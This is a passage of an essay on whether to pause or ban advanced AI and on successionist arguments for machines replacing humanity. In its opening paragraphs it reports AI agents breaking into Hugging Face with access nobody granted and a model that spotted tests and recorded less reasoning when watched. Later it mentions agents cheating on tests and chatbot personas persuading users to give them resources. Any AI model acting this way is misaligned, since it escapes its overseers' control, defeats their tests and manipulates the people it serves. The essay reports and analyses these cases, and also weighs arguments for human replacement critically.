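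Events in 2026 weakened this part of their case. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face took access that nobody had given them. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Astra could tell around half the time that it was being tested, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when testers told it that someone was reading. The testers told OpenAI that they could not determine whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway.

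The warnings now also come from inside the industry. In September, OpenAI's Pachocki called for "extreme caution" (Insurance Journal, *OpenAI Top Scientist Urges ‘Extreme Caution’ With Pace of AI*, 2026). He hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until there were shared safety standards (quoted in Sloan, *Pacing consensus*, 2026). His opinion does not supply the missing probabilities, so the objection to the numbers stands. But models that recognise their tests or break out of them are no longer hypothetical.

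### Learning through use

Critics of prior assurance also argue that people learn how to make a technology safe by using it. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a sepsis prediction tool made by Epic, a medical software company. It seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. It had learned to rely partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which doesn't help to spot a case early. Self-driving cars improved over two decades because each safer version could drive in more realistic conditions, which produced better data for the next. Waymo expanded cautiously and now leads on safety, while its more aggressive rival Cruise lost its licence and fell behind.

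Developers who follow this reasoning release a series of gradually more capable systems and fix the faults that users find, a practice called iterative deployment. The AI researcher Nora Belrose made a similar argument about safety research in *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023). Belrose expected a pause to send alignment research into a "winter" in which plausible but false ideas would become orthodoxy because nobody had the evidence to refute them.

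The main reply, which supporters of a ban rely on, is that learning by trial fails where the first error cannot be undone. As an invented example, if an industry must go through a hundred failures before its technology is safe, and each failure has a 1 percent chance of being impossible to recover from, the chance of getting through all hundred is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent. Aviation could learn from its crashes because each one killed only a tiny fraction of the world's people, so others could study what went wrong.

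Aviation regulators require evidence that a new airliner is safe before it carries passengers. Carlsmith thinks AI companies should have to make safety cases at least as detailed as those for commercial flight or nuclear power, and that the law should bar them from going ahead until a neutral third party has certified that they meet clear standards. Biologists set a precedent in research when they voluntarily suspended work on recombinant DNA in 1974 and met the following year at Asilomar in California to discuss how to do it safely. But Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* (2026) points out that commercial rivals hold back less readily than scientific ones. People died after Boeing, under pressure to catch up with Airbus, hid the limitations of its 737 Max.

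Narayanan and Kapoor would reject the premise that some AI failure could be beyond recovery. In *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), they argue that AI development has no critical point after which people can no longer stay in control, because a system's capabilities are not the same as its power. Trial and error is a good way to make AI safe if they are right, but if they are wrong, it could work well for years before a failure that leaves no chance to apply what people learned from it.

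Belrose's argument is weaker now than it was in 2023, because researchers could spend a pause studying today's models and, as Amodei points out, would have far more misbehaviour to examine. They would still lack evidence about more capable systems, so the worry remains.

OpenAI's agents broke out during a test, a stage at which releasing models gradually gives no protection. This weakens Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 assumption that AI's risks come mainly from deployment and much less from development.

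### Resilience instead of restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about the economy has held up better. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), they cite the journalist Derek Thompson, who agrees that AI is changing the labour market slowly. American growth was average, unemployment was below 5 percent, and employment and pay rose even in some jobs that had seemed vulnerable to AI. But Narayanan and Kapoor concede that slow adoption does not protect against attackers, who can use a new model without waiting for organisations to change how they work.

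Their answer to such attacks is resilience, the capacity of a system to withstand harm and adapt to it. A model cannot distinguish a marketer's request for a persuasive email from a fraudster's, so they would put the main defences at the point of attack, in email filters, browsers and staff training. Against bioweapons, they would screen orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous materials. These defences also work against attackers who use no AI, and they keep working if somebody steals a model.

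Restrictions on who may have powerful AI, which Narayanan and Kapoor call nonproliferation, depend on a single chokepoint, so one breakthrough that made training much cheaper could defeat them. Models that anyone can download are only months behind the best closed ones, so Narayanan and Kapoor think restrictions can delay the spread of powerful AI by a few months at most. If everyone relied on the same few models, a single flaw could also expose everyone, much as flaws in Windows let worms spread between computers in the 2000s.

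They call a government intervention extraordinary to the extent that it acts on anticipated harms, burdens people who are not directly responsible for the harm, and bypasses the normal process of government. A treaty banning superintelligence would clearly do the first two, though not necessarily the third. They cite past overreactions as a warning. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, the first draft of a Senate bill would have made it a crime to distribute any bomb-making information on the internet. The American government also restricted encryption software, which later became the basis of online banking. These examples show that governments can misjudge a new technology, but they are weaker evidence about one that might cause human extinction.

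The AI safety researcher David Krueger makes that point in the full title of an essay, where he calls other resilience efforts "meaningless if humanity goes extinct" (Krueger (2026), in *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority*). Narayanan and Kapoor reply that secure infrastructure would also limit what a misaligned AI could do. That is plausible for systems at today's level, but less so for one much better at attack than its opponents are at defence. They acknowledge that making powerful models widely available would help defenders if AI is a normal technology, but could release an uncontrollable superintelligence if it is not. They would do it cautiously and be ready to change course. Their analysis does not cover military AI.

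Gabe and Shimi (2026), in *The Destabilising Effect of Technology*, doubt that society can still reliably absorb technological shocks, partly because destructive uses of a technology are easier to find than constructive ones. Narayanan and Kapoor are themselves pessimistic about the American government, which by May 2026 had taken no concrete action even on measures both camps support, such as transparency rules and legal protection for safety researchers. They describe resilience as less burdensome than restriction, but it needs many more agencies, businesses and local governments to act.

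Events in 2026 gave the resilience view some support. Hugging Face contained the July intrusion itself. When Anthropic held back its Mythos model in April, it gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing so that they could repair their software. Restriction and resilience worked together in this case, since the delay was useful only because defenders could use it to make repairs. Narayanan and Kapoor call efforts like Project Glasswing important but insufficient.

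Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, now expect capabilities to keep improving quickly. They write that resilience "must become central" and that slowing the pace of change "can buy valuable time". They remain sceptical that AI can do open-ended research, because expert reviewers rejected the papers that AI agents wrote in their first trials. Those trials preceded OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra. AI can also speed up research without being able to write a good paper alone. Their position is closer to pacing than it was in 2025, though they would use the extra time to strengthen society's defences as well as align models.

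### How a pause could backfire

Some critics think a pause would do harm even if the danger is real. One worry, which Bostrom shares, is an overhang, in which chips and methods accumulate during a pause and developers can use them all at once when it ends. Carlsmith cites an estimate by Ho and colleagues (2024) that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a two-year pause would cut it to an eighth, so developers could do far more with the same chips, even without new ones. Researchers would then face a sudden jump in capability, without the intermediate models in which they might have found faults.

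A pause could also let less careful developers take the lead, since the careful ones are the most likely to obey it. For a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute to match a leader that had stopped, the compute needed would have to halve log₂ 10, or about 3.3, times. At the same rate of progress, that would take a little over two years, and a developer with a hundredth of the compute would take about four and a half. Carlsmith notes that progress might slow during a pause because fewer people would work on it, or speed up if AI did the research. Companies already fear losing ground to less careful competitors. Rodriguez reports that in 2025 OpenAI changed its safety framework to say that it might relax its own requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without them.

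Others fear that a pause would never end. *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (2026), by the pseudonymous wolajacy, argues that recent progress depends on heavy investment, and that a pause would frighten investors and cause an "AI winter" after which progress would be hard to restart. In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023), Matthew Barnett observes that governments and scientists have lifted some moratoriums quickly, as with recombinant DNA, while others became indefinite bans.

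Critics cannot count both of these dangers in full against the same pause, because an overhang builds up only if people keep paying for chips and research, and a winter comes when they stop. A pause could lead to either, depending on how it affects investment.

Carlsmith would address the overhang by applying safety standards at each new level of capability, rather than pausing once and then returning to racing. A developer with eight times the effective compute would therefore still have to move up in steps. This works only for developers who are subject to the rules. Stricter enforcement would catch more of the others, but it would also concentrate power in the way that worries Ball, and *Draconian measures can increase the risk of irrevocable catastrophe* warns that this could itself lead to disaster.

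In *Live disagreements with people around me*, the researcher Katja Grace (2026) thinks people worry far too much about stopping AI development for too long. She compares them to someone on fire who refuses to be put out in case they can never get warm again. If AI is as valuable as its supporters believe, she argues, people are unlikely to forget about it. Her comparison assumes that the danger is immediate and severe, and someone who doubts that will worry more about a long halt.

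The partial stops of 2026 lasted only weeks, too short to show whether a long pause would produce an overhang or a winter. But AI now does more of the work in AI research, which strengthens the overhang argument against any pause that covers only training. If existing models kept working on better methods during such a pause, those methods could accumulate faster than they did when Ho and colleagues made their estimate.

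## The case for accepting replacement by machines

Successionism is the view that it would be acceptable or good for machines to replace humanity. Unlike supporters of a ban, of pacing or of building soon, successionists do not treat the end of humanity as a loss. They include a winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science.

Writers on the subject make four claims, often without separating them: that replacement is inevitable, that it is permissible, that it would be good, and that people have a duty to bring it about. Expecting replacement is not a reason to welcome it, and something can be good without being a duty. For example, it is good to give half of one's income to charity, but it is not wrong to give less.

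### Moravec's descendants

Moravec's book *Mind Children* (1988) is mostly a forecast. Moravec notes that people pass on culture as well as genes. Culture changes much faster than genes, especially since the invention of printing, but so far it has needed human bodies to carry it. He predicts that "our DNA will find itself out of a job" once machines can maintain, copy and improve themselves, because culture can then pass from one generation of machines to the next without us.

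Moravec welcomes this because he thinks biology preserves the mind poorly. Our genes usually survive us in our relatives, but much of what a person has learned dies with them. If knowledge and thought are what matter most about humanity, machines that carry them further are our descendants in the way that counts. Moravec also expected machines to become conscious, starting from robots' internal models of the world. The case for optimism depends on this, because unconscious machines could preserve and extend human knowledge, but nobody would be there to enjoy it.

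In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Preface*, Moravec judged that his earlier book's short-term predictions had held up well, except for the household robots, which had not appeared. He projected that thousand-dollar computers would reach humanlike competence within forty years. Even a good record of predicting what machines can do is not evidence about whether they feel anything.

### Shiller's argument

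The philosopher Derek Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017), gives the fullest argument that replacement would be good. It runs as follows:

1. We should make life much better for those who come after us whenever this would cost us relatively little, even if our choice changes who they turn out to be.
2. We will be able to create artificial beings whose lives are much better than ours.
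3. Resources are limited, and such beings would make better use of them than we do.
4. Once this is possible, we should therefore engineer our own extinction and devote the resources to them.

Shiller calls replacement the "good and decent thing" for us to do as a species, but deliberately takes no position on whether it is an obligation. He rules out force and suicide, and says nobody should be barred from having children. He also accepts that readers may reject the conclusion and infer that one of the premises is false.

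### Whether possible beings have claims on us

Shiller uses climate change to support the principle about future generations. Large policies affect who meets whom and when they have children, so after a few generations a different policy will have produced different people. Suppose we wreck the climate for a small economic gain. The people who suffer for it two centuries from now would never have existed otherwise, so if their lives are still worth living, we have not made any of them worse off. Most of us still think doing this would be wrong. Shiller concludes that we can have a moral reason to prefer a future with better lives in it even when no particular person gains.

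He then argues that a reason to avoid a much worse future is also a reason to choose a much better one. People usually distinguish between harming someone and failing to help them, but that distinction applies only when a particular person ends up better or worse off, and here each choice leads to different people existing.

The argument requires only the premise that, if some beings will exist in any case, it is better that they be the ones who would have better lives. It does not require a merely possible machine to have a right to exist. Julian Savulescu had already defended a similar principle for parents, arguing that they should select the child they expect to have the best life. Shiller extends the choice from embryos to machines.

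A critic could reply that harms to future generations count for more than benefits. Shiller answers that almost every policy with distant effects does some harm, so if benefits counted for nothing, we could hardly do anything. But benefits might count for something, though less than harms. If a benefit had half the weight of an equal harm, we could still adopt any policy that did more than twice as much good as harm. Replacement would then be justified only if machine lives were much better than ours.

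On the person-affecting view, the principle is false, since no existing person gains when a happy machine is created instead of a human child. Bostrom's case for building soon rests on the view that only people now alive matter, while Shiller's proposal makes sense only if others matter too, so nobody can count both arguments in full. One objection to the person-affecting view is that it gives no reason to protect the climate for people born long after we are dead, or to regret that humanity will have no more children, except as far as living people care about these things.

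### Whether the machines would live well, or feel anything

Shiller assumes that engineers will be able to give an artificial mind any morally relevant feature of a natural one, including consciousness, love and the capacity for joy, and that they can fairly easily leave out our vices. Evolution shaped people to survive rather than to be happy, so we age, want things we cannot have, and treat outsiders cruelly. Designers could instead make beings who were wise, caring, good-humoured and always healthy.

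Shiller replies that if some hardship makes life better, designers can build the right amount into the machines' lives. He thinks it would be a remarkable coincidence if humans already had the best possible lifespan and amount of misery. He doubts that medicine could improve people as much as design could improve machines, because the human body was not designed to be easy to repair.

Shiller's argument for replacement covers only machines whose traits we can choose, although he sees something selfish in the fear of machines we cannot control. Developers cannot yet reliably stop their agents from cheating on a test, let alone give them an emotionally stable inner life. Anyone persuaded by Shiller therefore has good reason to oppose building a superintelligence with today's methods, since it might kill us and then have a bad life, or no inner life at all.

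That last possibility is the most serious. Shiller suggests, without claiming to prove that machines can be conscious, that if artificial neurons can do the work of natural ones, and the resulting creature acts as we do because of similar processes, we should think it has similar experiences, as we do with animals. This reasoning fits today's language models poorly because they are not copies of brains. They learn to produce humanlike text from human writing, so they would describe feelings fluently whether or not they had any. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024), notes that consciousness in humans seems closely linked to brain waves, which existing AIs lack, and that it may accompany only a few of the useful ways of processing information.

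If the machines feel nothing, their world contains no well-being, and replacement amounts to extinction, even if industry continues. A high expected value can hide this danger. Suppose, for illustration, that machine lives would be twice as good as ours if the machines were conscious and worth nothing if they were not. Replacement then has a higher expected value than continuing as we are whenever the chance of consciousness exceeds one half. At 60 percent, the calculation favours replacement despite a 40 percent chance of ending all experience on Earth that people value.

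Shiller's own way of counting gives a strong reason to delay replacement and study consciousness first. If the successors could flourish for a million years, a century of study would take up a ten-thousandth of that time. The delay would be worthwhile if it raised the chance of success by as little as a hundredth of a percentage point. People who want to replace humanity for the sake of the far future therefore have less reason to hurry than almost anyone else in this debate.

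### Whether there is room for both

Even if machines would live very good lives, that alone would not mean that humans should go extinct. Shiller's argument for extinction also depends on competition for land, energy and raw materials. Human bodies are a certain size and need a certain amount of food, and farming already takes up a large part of the Earth's surface. Many more machines could live good lives on the same resources if they needed no organic food.

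This step is weaker than the others. The Earth intercepts less than a billionth of the Sun's light, so artificial beings would give up very little by leaving the whole planet to humans if they can live in space. The competition is serious only if they have to stay on Earth. Shiller allows that we could keep a token number of humans in small communities for the sake of diversity, though he thinks machines designed to differ from one another could supply more diversity than we do.

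The same reasoning also applies to other animals. In a footnote, Shiller says it is about as plausible that we should eradicate all animal life on Earth and give its resources to artificial creatures, which would end the suffering of wild animals. Many readers will take this as a sign that the argument went wrong earlier. A defender can answer that the conclusion feels wrong only because we are used to nature as it is.

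### Having no more children, or killing

Shiller wants humanity to end by generational replacement or gradual decline. If every couple had one child, each generation would be half the size of the one before, and a population of eight billion would shrink to one person in about 33 generations, or roughly a thousand years. Nobody's life would be shortened, and Shiller expects the last humans to have their artificial progeny for company.

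However, his respect for people's freedom to have children makes this ending unlikely. Some people would keep having large families, and their descendants would make up more of each new generation. Unless nearly everyone in every generation agreed, humanity would shrink for a while and then grow again, so an extinction that has to be voluntary may never happen.

Some people who count well-being in Shiller's way would not insist on that. If the world's eight billion people have 40 years left on average, killing them all would destroy 320 billion years of life. A trillion machines with lives as good as ours would live that many years in about four months. On a simple utilitarian sum, the loss from killing everyone would be small compared with the gain, if it brought the machines' world about sooner. *Superhuman Moral Standing* discusses the related case of a "utility monster", a being capable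 of so much more happiness than a human that classical utilitarianism might give its interests far greater weight than ours. Ruling out the killing requires another principle, such as a right to life or the person-affecting view, which holds that a death is a loss to someone but a birth that never happens is not.

In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander imagines an alien fleet coming to kill us and take the Earth's resources. The aliens are conscious, have hopes and dreams, and are more advanced than we are. Almost everyone would still want to fight them off, and calling this prejudice would be as strange as calling Native Americans racist for not wanting English colonists to wipe them out. Alexander would be most willing to accept replacement by AI that did not want to replace us by force.

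In 2024 the philosophers Andrea Lavazza and Murilo Vilaça made a weaker proposal, that artificial successors become humanity's heirs if extinction threatens. This avoids most of Shiller's difficulties. Nobody would have to die or give up having children for the machines' sake, and the machines' lives would not have to be better than human lives, since the alternative would be no successors at all. The machines would still have to be conscious to be worth much as heirs. The proposal also depends on knowing when extinction threatens, because if building the heirs is itself dangerous, preparing them too early could cause human extinction.

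### Page, Sutton and Faggella

Larry Page, Google's cofounder, is the best-known person linked with successionism, but the evidence for his views comes from other people. Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*, reports Elon Musk's testimony, given in his own lawsuit against OpenAI, that Page called him a "specieist" in 2015 for favouring humans over future digital life. The term implies that loyalty to one's species is a prejudice like racism. Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections* gives a fuller account of the testimony, in which Musk asked what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and Page said that would be fine so long as the AI survived.

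Max Tegmark, who heard Page and Musk argue at Musk's birthday party that year, described Page's view in his book *Life 3.0*. According to Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, which quotes at length from a Wall Street Journal essay by David A. Price, Page regarded digital life as a natural and desirable step in cosmic evolution and thought it would be wrong to restrain digital minds. Tegmark is not a neutral witness either, since he leads the institute that wants superintelligence banned, but the two accounts agree on the main point.

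The charge of speciesism has some force against people who would value a human above a machine with the same inner life only because the human is human, though some philosophers defend some partiality towards our own species. It does not apply to people who doubt that the machine has an inner life or who object to being killed.

Richard Sutton, the Turing Award winner, has explained his view in public. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Patel's *Richard Sutton* (2025), he gave a four-part argument that succession is inevitable:

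1. No government or organisation runs the world, and people do not agree on how it should be run.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at human-level intelligence and will go on to superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

The lack of a world government makes a lasting halt harder, but countries have made treaties without one, and Sutton's "eventually" could mean centuries from now. Narayanan and Kapoor would reject his last step, since they hold that capability does not automatically bring power. Sutton also says that the successors might be augmented humans, which makes his conclusion less drastic than it sounds.

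Patel accepted all four steps but still did not find them comforting. Sutton had said we could choose to see AIs as our offspring and be proud of them, or to see them as alien and be horrified. Patel pointed out that the Nazis were human too, and that we would worry about handing power to a future generation of them. He would treat AIs as a sensible parent treats children, trying to give them integrity and good values without planning their lives. Sutton asked whether there were any universal values we could all agree on, but he also said that change should be voluntary.

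On other occasions Sutton has gone further, and *My cover story in Jacobin on AI capitalism and the x-risk* quotes him as saying that AI could displace us from existence and that "we should not resist succession". When Price asked whether he would be at peace with AIs wiping out humanity, he replied, in the extracts on Slashdot, that he saw nothing sacred about human DNA, and that it would be OK if people really were holding the universe back from being the best it could be. That condition assumes a lot, and his answer is hard to reconcile with his wish for voluntary change, since the people being wiped out would not have chosen it.

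Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, argues for building a "worthy successor", an AI so far beyond us that we would want it to take over. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes an invitation-only symposium he held on the idea in New York in September 2025. He told the audience that the flame of consciousness may be the rarest and most precious thing in the universe, and that humanity is only the torch now carrying it. He asked, if AI could carry it much further, and have forms of bliss and moral value that we cannot imagine, shouldn't we let it?

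Vox argues that this is no longer a fringe view, and notes that people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended the symposium. But those who attended did not necessarily agree with the view, and some of the guests wanted to enhance humans rather than replace them. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier, whom Price also interviewed, thinks that few people hold the view but that those who do have great influence.

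One guest, a researcher at a major AI company, said he was content for humans not to survive, because AIs trained on human text would carry on the human spirit. Faggella's argument does not support this, because text can preserve what people said about the flame without preserving the flame itself.

### What successors would have to be like

Most of these advocates therefore attach conditions. The title of Faggella's interview with the astronomer Martin Rees, *If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside*, makes consciousness the condition. Alexander would want successors to be conscious, distinct individuals who care about art, science and philosophy. He doubts that all this would happen by default. A system that ruthlessly pursued one goal would study physics because physics is useful, but it might have no use for music.

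He also does not expect people to stay involved by merging with the machines. For about ten years after a computer beat the world chess champion, teams of grandmasters and chess programs could beat programs playing alone, but now the human adds nothing.

Assurance that a successor is worthy is different from assurance that people stay in control. A system can pass either test and fail the other:

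| Kind of AI system | Do people stay in control? | Would it be a worthy successor? |
|---|---|---|
| Obedient, feels nothing | Yes | No |
| Independent, feels nothing | No | No |
| Obedient, conscious but miserable | Yes | No |
| Independent, conscious, lives well and treats others well | No | Perhaps |

Safety researchers at AI companies mostly work on control. Engineers can test, if imperfectly, whether a system obeys an order to shut down, but there is no agreed test for whether it feels anything. In this respect, the successionists' condition is harder to meet than the one in the Statement on Superintelligence.

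### Christiano's good successors

In a 2018 post, later analysed in *Thinking about morally valuable unaligned AI*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano called an AI a good successor if he would rather give it control of the world than accept a gamble with a 90 percent chance of an aligned AI and a 10 percent chance of extinction. If extinction is worth 0 and an aligned AI 100, a good successor must be worth at least 90. He roughly guessed that the flourishing of unaligned AI might make up for a quarter of the value lost by failing to align it, but he thought more reflection could lower that figure to zero or raise it above 90 percent.

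Christiano thinks people who trust our AI descendants are influenced by comparing them with children. He finds it just as reasonable to compare AIs with corporations, and asks whether we would be happy for an automated PepsiCo to spread through the universe maximising its profits. He considers both comparisons inaccurate, so neither can settle whether that trust is justified.

He also distinguishes whether an AI deserves our concern from whether the universe would go well under its control, two questions that compassionate people may confuse. A conscious AI might deserve kind treatment and still want to fill the galaxy with something worthless. People may also misjudge which AIs deserve concern, since companies will be able to build systems that are very good at winning sympathy.

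*Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* suggests that people dismiss unaligned AI because they picture a machine that turns everything into paperclips. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, Barnett expects unaligned AIs to be conscious and to share human social and moral concepts, and he sees little reason to think they deserve life and liberty less than we do. The shared concepts are plausible because AIs are trained on human writing. But a system can understand a moral concept without acting on it, and a right to life and liberty is much narrower than a right to decide everyone's future.

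Christiano still thinks some unaligned AIs would be good successors. Suppose engineers simulated evolution until it produced a civilisation much like ours, then gave that civilisation control of the real world. Its members would not share all our goals, but they would have come about in much the same way as we did. If every civilisation in the universe did this instead of running a 10 percent risk of extinction, they would in effect trade places, and all would be safer. To exclude ruthless civilisations, each would hand over control only to one that tests showed would do the same in its place. Christiano admits that the scheme is "completely insane" and hopelessly impractical. He uses it to argue that if even one unaligned successor would be acceptable, there are probably many, and it is worth knowing which.

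One reader objected that we would welcome such a civilisation only because we expected its values to resemble ours, and so it would be aligned in the sense that matters. If so, finding a worthy successor is part of the alignment problem, and successionists cannot avoid that problem by giving up on human control. Alexander similarly concludes that making a successor we could be proud of takes the same work as making one we could trust with humanity's fate.

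In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues that AIs should make most high-stakes decisions, but only once they are aligned, coherent and well tested. He also wants their values to keep changing as they reflect. Humans would give up control but would not necessarily be replaced, and the handover would be hard to reverse if the AIs' values changed for the worse.

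Christiano would turn to a successor, even one that is probably good, only as a fallback in case alignment proves too difficult. Handing the world to the wrong successor can't be undone, while people who have an aligned AI can take their time deciding what should come after them and can still step aside later.

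## The case against replacement, even by safe machines

Many people would refuse to make way for a successor even if it passed every test in the last section and was conscious, happy, kind, and willing to wait until people were ready. Some of their reasons concern only the people alive today. Others concern humanity's future, or particular things that people have made and care about. A successionist who answers one of these reasons may not have answered the others.

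### What would be bad about dying out

In *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction* (2025), Émile Torres separates the process of going extinct from the state of being extinct. Nearly everyone agrees that the process would be bad if it involved suffering or early death. They disagree about whether being extinct would itself be bad.

Extinction is exactly as bad as the way it happens, according to what Torres calls equivalence views. A catastrophe that killed everyone would be the worst possible, because no other could have as many victims, but the absence of people afterwards would not make it worse. Torres holds this view, with some qualifications. According to further-loss views, the absence of people is also bad, and perhaps much worse than the deaths. The philosopher Derek Parfit thought the difference between 99 percent and 100 percent of humanity dying was far greater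 than the difference between peace and 99 percent dying. According to pro-extinctionist views, a world without us would be better than this one, because life contains so much suffering or because we destroy other species. Almost everyone who holds such a view still condemns killing people to bring that world about.

Members of the further-loss camp disagree about replacement because they disagree about who counts as human. Bostrom has defined humanity as intelligent life that originated on Earth. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill include non-biological descendants if their moral status is at least comparable to ours. By these definitions, machines could kill all of us without causing human extinction. Torres says this would be more like genocide than the murder of all humanity.

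| View | Everyone freely stops having children and machines take over | Machines kill everyone and take over |
|---|---|---|
| Only the manner of extinction matters | Not bad | Terrible, because of the deaths and suffering |
| Extinction is a further loss, and only our species counts | Very bad | Worse still |
| Extinction is a further loss, but worthy machines count too | Little or no further loss | Terrible for the victims, but the future is not lost |
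| A world without humans is better | Good, if the machines do not suffer or ruin nature | Terrible while it happens, better afterwards |

The best-known further-loss argument is a poor defence of humans in particular. The astronomer Carl Sagan calculated that if our population stayed constant for another ten million years, some 500 trillion more people would be born. Writers who expect us to settle the universe put the possible number of digital people at 10⁵⁸ or more. If extinction is bad because it prevents so many good lives, the same argument favours machines, because they would be able to create more of those lives than we could.

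Pro-extinctionists don't have to welcome machines either. The nineteenth-century German philosopher Eduard von Hartmann wanted to end all life in the universe because he thought existence was full of suffering. By his standard, a planet of conscious machines would be no better if they suffered too.

### Harm and consent

Replacement by killing is wrong on all the views in the table. Ending humanity through childlessness is harder to fault if only the interests of living people matter. Torres imagines a superintelligence that convinces everyone that having children is wrong, so humanity dies out over 120 years. If it used good arguments and coerced nobody, someone with an equivalence view would have no objection. The philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns reaches a similar conclusion from contractualism, the view that an act is wrong if it breaks a principle nobody could reasonably reject. She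 thinks nobody could reasonably reject a principle allowing extinction that did no involuntary harm to the interests of people now alive.

That condition is hard to meet. People who wanted grandchildren would have none because of other people's choices. Torres also argues that the last generations could suffer in a way that victims of other disasters do not, because they could no longer comfort one another with the thought that it was not the end of the world. David Benatar, who thinks it is wrong to have children, concedes that the last people's lives might be miserable enough to justify creating a few more people to soften the decline. Shiller promises the last people the company of machines, which would help with loneliness but not with grief at being the last.

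It would also be hard to tell whether consent was free. Jan Kulveit, who criticised Bostrom's surgery comparison, warns in *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025) against mistaking progress in persuasion for progress in moral philosophy. He points out that some personas of ChatGPT's 4o model have already persuaded users to give them resources and to campaign for AI rights. If a far more persuasive system got everyone to agree to die out, their agreement might show only how persuasive the system was.

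### Heirs for a dying humanity

Lavazza and Vilaça would turn to artificial heirs only if extinction threatened. Alexandre Erler, in *AI Successors Worth Creating?* (2024), objects that they accept extinction too quickly. The money and talent needed to prepare the heirs might do more good if spent on preventing the disaster, including through AI safety work.

The plan may also fail against one of the dangers it is meant to cover. A hostile superintelligence that killed us might well stop the heirs from taking over, if only to take the computers they would run on. Lavazza and Vilaça reply that a network of heirs, ready in advance, might be able to resist it. Erler answers that anyone who could build friendly machines powerful enough to do that would already have solved the problem of AI safety, and the machines could then save humanity instead of replacing it.

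Lavazza and Vilaça also seem to allow that the heirs might continue our memories and beliefs without having any experiences. Erler grants that this is coherent. On some theories of identity, we might even survive as such machines. But he asks how many of us would choose to live extra years like a sleepwalker, unaware of anything, even if we wrote great books or played superb chess. If few would want this for themselves, it is hard to see why a world of such machines would be worth preparing.

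Erler does not reject the whole plan. He thinks having no fallback could be irresponsible, and he finds the case for the plan much stronger if the heirs are conscious. He also describes a "benign" extinction, in which our species disappears but its members survive by changing into something else. Whether that would count as replacement depends on whether the same people survive the change.

### The human prejudice

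The philosopher Bernard Williams answered Larry Page's charge that Elon Musk was a "specieist" long before the two men argued. In "The Human Prejudice", a lecture reported at the time in The Daily Princetonian's *Finding humanity in movie aliens* (2002), he defended our special concern for other humans. He thought it was enough that humans are more important to us. He did not claim that they are more important from the point of view of the universe, because he thought the universe has no point of view from which anything could be important or unimportant.

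Christopher Grau, in *A Sensible Speciesism?* (2016), explains how Williams answered the charge. Philosophers such as Peter Singer say that we should care about properties like sentience or rationality, not membership of a species. Williams asks why those properties matter. If they matter because we care about them, then being human matters too, because we also care about that. If they matter because the universe is simply better for containing them, the critic is relying on the cosmic point of view that Williams thinks does not exist. The same question applies to Daniel Faggella, who calls consciousness perhaps the most precious thing in the universe without saying to whom it is precious.

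Critics have a reasonable reply. *Bernard Williams, The “Human Prejudice” (“privilege”)*, a set of university teaching notes, suggests that ethics can start from the badness of suffering without any cosmic viewpoint. Pain is bad for whoever feels it, while being human is not good in the same obvious way. This reply gives us a strong reason not to hurt conscious machines, a weaker reason to create them, and an even weaker reason to leave them the Earth.

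In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander imagined an alien fleet coming to kill us and take our resources. Williams had earlier imagined a harder case, in which the aliens are wiser and better than we are and conclude that the world would be better without us. In another version, they would painlessly remove our prejudices and some of our cultural peculiarities. Williams thought that people who recognised no loyalty to humanity would struggle to explain why they should resist. He compared resistance to a people's defence of its culture against outsiders who want to absorb it, but admitted that such loyalties have often led to lies and violence.

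Singer thought it far-fetched that a fair and well-informed judge could ever find our removal to be the only way to avoid much greater misery, but said that if this were true, we should side with what is right over our own tribe. Julian Savulescu, whose principle about choosing children Shiller borrows, said we could still resist out of self-interest. Grau objects that this changes the subject, because Williams had asked whether resistance could be morally right. Singer and Williams agree about what follows from impartial morality, but Williams takes it as a reason to give up impartial morality. Grau doubts that argument will ever settle such a disagreement.

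### Family feeling or prejudice

Nina Panickssery makes a more personal case in *Why I am not a successionist* (2025). She concedes that a definition of value that required flesh and blood would be hard to justify. She opposes replacement because she prefers her own kind, just as she prefers her relatives to strangers with similar traits. She would not kill or sterilise her family to make room for smarter, kinder and happier people.

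Partiality to humans resembles love of family in some ways. Parents do not have to believe that their children are the best in the world, and they would not exchange them for better ones. Nor do they expect other parents to love those children more than their own. Panickssery describes her preference for humans in the same way, and does not present it as a truth that everyone must accept. It follows that conscious machines could be just as loyal to their own kind. Under her argument, people may resist replacement, but the machines have no reason to yield.

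The comparison is weaker in other respects. Family love grows out of a life shared with particular people, but most humans are strangers to us, and the humans of the year 3000 do not exist. Racists also claim to feel loyalty to strangers because of common descent. The teaching notes on Williams therefore ask why loyalty to a species should be acceptable when loyalty to a race or a sex is not.

Williams answered that racists and sexists usually defend their preference with false claims, for example about intelligence, whereas people who favour humans seldom offer any further reason. Savulescu replies that this difference is accidental, since a racist could also treat race as a reason in itself. Williams also contrasted oppressed people, who eventually speak up for themselves, with animals, who never will. This contrast does not carry over to AI, because machines already talk and some argue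 for their own rights. Their speech does not prove that they feel anything, but if they did, nobody could say that they had never objected.

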